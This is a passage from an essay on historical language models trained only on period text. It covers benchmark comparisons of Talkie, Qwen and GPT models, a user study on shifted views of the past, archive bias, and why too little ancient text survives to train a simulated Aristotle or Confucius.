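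The researchers scored the models in two ways. For likelihood scoring, the model writes nothing. The researchers calculate how probable it finds the authentic answer and each wrong one, averaged over the tokens so that long answers are not penalised:

score(a) = (1/T) Σ log P(wₜ | question, w₁ … wₜ₋₁)

Here T is the number of tokens in answer a. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Computing the score requires the model's probabilities, so the researchers tested only models with public parameters.

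For free generation, the model writes its own answer. On 520 simpler questions, a Claude model compares that answer with the authentic one, without knowing which is which, and the model passes if its answer is at least as good. On the other 346, another Claude model compares it with several authentic and wrong answers, and the researchers place it on a scale using the Bradley–Terry model, which works much like chess ratings. If answers a and b have strengths θₐ and θ_b, then

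P(a beats b) = e^θₐ / (e^θₐ + e^θ_b)

They set the scale so that authentic answers average 90 out of 100.

One question is what a US Army engineer thought in 1861 about whether rifled guns would replace smooth-bored ones on the coast. GPT-4o's answer, which recommended keeping both "until rifled technology matures further", scored about 16 out of 100. The judge did not record its reasons, but the researchers suspect the answer scored low because that phrase is too confident about the future.

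The judge's rankings agreed with those of human readers 69 per cent of the time, and the readers agreed with one another 67 per cent of the time. Neither figure is high, though the researchers deliberately included many close cases.

### Why the ranking reverses

Talkie's developers also released a twin with the same design and training budget, but trained on modern web text. Comparing the two is the best available test of what period text contributes. The first two columns of figures show how often each model preferred the authentic answer, and the last two show scores for the text it wrote. A dash means *Chronologic* does not report a result.

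| Model | Cloze, by likelihood | Passages, by likelihood | Cloze, written | Passages and dialogue, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, before conversational training | 39.5% | 24.9% | 1.5 | 12.6 |
| Talkie, after conversational training | 37.4% | 23.8% | 6.3 | 32.9 |
| Talkie's modern twin | 18.2% | 13.6% | – | – |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6% | 9.5% | 7.3 | 13.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period books | 36.2% | 14.9% | – | – |
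| GPT-4o | – | – | 35.0 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | – | – | 91.0 | 71.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 93.0 | 71.4 |

When scored by the likelihood it assigned to the answers, Talkie did about twice as well as its twin and better than every other model tested. Some modern models did worse than random guessing because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in modern prose than to authentic ones. Part of Talkie's lead therefore comes from familiarity with old prose, which a model can have without reasoning as the period's writers did.

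Fine-tuning closed much of the gap with fewer resources. After training on 119 period books, a small Qwen model nearly matched Talkie on cloze questions but remained well behind on passages, where the answer depends more on who is speaking. This fits the 2025 finding that fine-tuning can reproduce a period's style without convincing expert readers.

When the models had to write the missing phrase, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra were far ahead. The two scoring methods test different abilities, which explains most of the reversal. Before conversational training, Talkie preferred the authentic phrase in 39.5 per cent of cloze questions but scored only 1.5 when it had to write one. Its knowledge of the period can't explain the difference, because the model and the questions were the same. Writing the phrase requires understanding the instruction and the logic of the passage, and Talkie is poor at following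 instructions even after conversational training.

The newer commercial models also reason at length before they answer, and they seem to recognise bad imitations, so they may be able to correct their own. When the researchers asked reasoning models to choose between the authentic answer and one of the models' own failed attempts, they chose the authentic one 71 to 84 per cent of the time.

Talkie's other difficulty is that its training text covers more than a century, and its answers don't always match the intended period. Breen asked a hundred copies what year it was, and the median answer was around 1860. In *Chronologic*, its prose sounded on average about 13 years too late for the date requested, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra. Commercial models can also use information about the speaker well. When the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the wrong descriptions of speakers, its score for passages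 and dialogue fell from 68.0 to 54.3.

The results for period training are mixed. Talkie wrote better passages than GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, and the likelihood test included no commercial models. Likelihood is also the better measure for some research. For example, a historian could describe different dates and speakers to a model and see how the probability of a rule from a conduct book changes. Underwood and colleagues say that no model is reliable enough for this yet.

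Written answers matter most, though, for a simulated thinker who answers questions. The best score for these was 71.7 on a scale where authentic answers average 90, so the imitations remain recognisable. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on the difference between past and present, and they cite Gadamer's fusion of horizons in support. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that a model doesn't have to be ignorant of the present to write well as someone from the past, but none of the study's questions concerns ancient ethics.

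### What 240 people learned from Talkie

Yakura and colleagues asked participants to rate, on a seven-point scale, how much people a hundred years ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. Participants gave their ratings before and after working with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. The average rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among the 121 who worked with Talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among the 119 who worked with GPT-5.5. Neither group significantly changed its opinion of people today.

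This effect on users could occur even if Talkie were inaccurate, since a model that exaggerated the prejudices of 1930 might lower people's opinion of the past even further. The participants also knew they were talking to a historical model, and many asked it about women's rights, race and homosexuality, subjects on which they expected its views to differ from theirs. The researchers acknowledge that these subjects, rather than the period as a whole, may account for some of the change.

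The researchers compared Talkie's answers with old opinion surveys. Eight of their twelve subjects came from Gallup questions, and Talkie's answer matched the majority's on five of them. Coin tosses would match at least five out of eight about 36 per cent of the time, so this is hardly evidence that Talkie represents public opinion. It isn't strong evidence against it either, because the polls date from 1936 to 1969 and some of the mismatches may reflect real changes in opinion after Talkie's cutoff. The researchers treat the comparison as a check on Talkie's "voice".

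### Archives and minds

*What Do Historical Language Models Model?* (Poibeau, 2026), a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, explains why better polling data would not remove the difficulty. Poibeau argues that historical language models represent the surviving archive and do not simulate past minds or populations. Literacy, genre and preservation all affect what an archive contains, so Poibeau proposes a "validity ladder" that separates textual, discursive and population-level claims.

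Talkie's answer about striking children illustrates the difference. A textual claim would be that surviving texts from before 1930 often defend the practice. A discursive claim would be that defending it was a recognised position in public debate. Supporting that claim requires knowing who wrote the texts, for whom and against whom. A claim about the population would be that most parents in 1930 approved of the practice, and many of those parents never published anything. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before it.

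Period archives represent some kinds of writing and some groups of people far more than others. Parliamentary and legal texts make up 37 per cent of the documents in *TimeCapsule*'s corpus, while philosophy makes up less than 1 per cent. Masculine pronouns are about five times as common as feminine ones. When Breen asked 70 copies of Talkie about themselves, nearly all the answers described men, many of them living in London, with professions that included physician and gentleman. *History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, 2025), a discussion of Ranke-4B by its developers, reports a similar warning that such models condense archives that are uneven because only some texts survived and were digitised.

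Poibeau's argument is less damaging for a simulated philosopher than for a simulated public. What Aristotle argues about slavery and whether the *Analects* calls a sheep thief's son upright for staying silent are both questions about texts. The question of what most of Confucius's disciples believed goes beyond the texts, but few users need it answered. The harder problem with simulating a philosopher is that the archive also contains what everyone else wrote about him.

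A period model can therefore be faithful to the wrong period. Talkie's picture of Aristotle probably comes largely from Victorian translations and school teaching, and its picture of Confucius from writers such as Legge. It might do quite well at simulating an English gentleman of 1880 explaining Aristotle. To simulate Aristotle himself this way, developers would need to train a model on texts from his own time.

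### Too few words

Far too little ancient writing survives to train a model on it alone. A common rule is that training uses computing power most efficiently with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Talkie, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, fits this rule exactly. Kocur applies the rule to a carefully annotated collection of a million Polish words and concludes that the collection would support a model of only about 100,000 parameters.

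Rough counts allow the same calculation for ancient texts. The *Thesaurus Linguae Graecae*, a digital library, holds about 110 million words of Greek from Homer to the fall of Constantinople in 1453. Aristotle's surviving works come to about a million words. Chinese texts handed down from before the Qin unification in 221 BCE may total two million characters, of which the *Analects* has about 16,000. The table assumes 2.2 tokens for each Greek word, as in Kocur's Polish corpus, and one for each Chinese character, as in Lüshi-1840.

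| Training text | Tokens | Parameters it would support | How many times larger Talkie's corpus is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek to 1453 | 240 million | 12 million | 1,100 |
| Aristotle | 2.2 million | 110,000 | 120,000 |
| Pre-Qin Chinese | 2 million | 100,000 | 130,000 |
| *Analects* | 16,000 | 800 | 16 million |

The conclusion would hold even if any of these counts were wrong by a factor of two or three. The rule is not a strict limit, because developers can train a larger model by repeating the text. Lüshi-1840 was trained on a corpus with only about 1.3 characters per parameter, and went through it nearly five times. At that ratio, Aristotle's works would support about 1.7 million parameters, and repeating them would not add new arguments.

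*TimeCapsule* has 1.2 billion parameters, roughly 700 times as many as a model trained only on Aristotle would have. Luo and colleagues asked it about 394 events from before its cutoff, and none of its answers was correct by their strict standard. The Aristotle model would have even less chance of explaining to a user why lending at interest is unnatural.

Training on all surviving Greek text would allow a larger model, but most of that text is later than Aristotle, and much of it is by Christian and Byzantine authors. The simulated Aristotle would therefore be influenced by centuries of commentary on his own work. The same problem affects Latin. *The Latin Language Evolved Over Time, Masked Models Disregard That* (Cuscito, Ferrara and Ruskov, 2025) reports that developers of Latin models rarely take historical divisions into account, and that this harms the models' performance. A simulated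 Seneca built on such a model might use a word in the sense that medieval theologians gave it.

### Confucius before 1840

Lüshi-1840 is the closest thing to a period-trained model for any of the three traditions. It learned from classical Chinese texts, which contain no English translations of *ren*, and it handles some aspects of its period well. Liu tested whether it could match people to their courtesy names, the second names that educated Chinese took as adults. For people who died before 1800, it was right 82 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a modern model seven times its size.

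But Confucius died in 479 BCE, more than 2,300 years before the cutoff. If pre-Qin texts total about two million characters, they make up less than 0.2 per cent of Lüshi-1840's corpus. Liu repeated texts from before the Han dynasty up to two and a half times during training, which would raise their share to about 0.4 per cent. Much more of the corpus comes from later periods. Books labelled as Qing supplied more than a third of the training text, which shrank from 1.24 billion tokens to 773 million when Liu built a version without them.

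Liu describes the corpus as weighted towards official histories, commentaries on the classics, and the Buddhist and Daoist canons. The sayings of Confucius therefore appear in the training data mainly alongside commentary. The sentence "overcome self, return to ritual, is *ren*" is probably followed by Zhu Xi's explanation of it many more times than by any text from someone who knew Confucius's disciples. Nothing in the model's training indicates that the sentence is more than sixteen centuries older than the explanation.

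Liu found that the version without Qing books was worse at matching courtesy names even for people born before 1560, long before the Qing dynasty began. Liu attributes this to Qing authors having written much of what survives about earlier people. Removing later texts can therefore make a model less informed about the earlier period as well as less anachronistic.

Even the oldest texts in Lüshi-1840 carry punctuation that modern editors added, and punctuation can change what a passage teaches. In *Analects* 8.9, Confucius seems to say that the common people can be made to follow a path but not to understand it. Some modern readers place the pauses differently, so that he recommends teaching the people whatever they don't yet understand. Both versions use the same characters, so an editor who punctuates the passage is also interpreting it.

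*Chronologic*'s first method could test this model on the case of the stolen sheep without any conversational training. A specialist would write the case in classical Chinese with several possible endings and measure which one the model gives the highest probability. If that were the ending in which the son conceals his father, the reason might be imperial law, which required him to do so, and not the *Analects*. It would be more informative to test definitions of *ren*. If the model gave "the principle of love" a higher probability than the explanations in the *Analects*, its answer would be that of a follower of Zhu Xi.

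That would be a good answer for an examination candidate in 1700. Period training suits thinkers who wrote a great deal and whose contemporaries did too, such as Zhu Xi or John Stuart Mill. Yakura and colleagues suggest further training a period model on one person's writings up to a certain date, then testing it against that person's later work. Mill published for about fifty years, so a developer could train on his writings up to 1850 and check whether the model anticipates the arguments of *Utilitarianism*, which appeared in 1861. The *Analects* is too short for such a test, and nobody knows the order in which Confucius said most of what it records.
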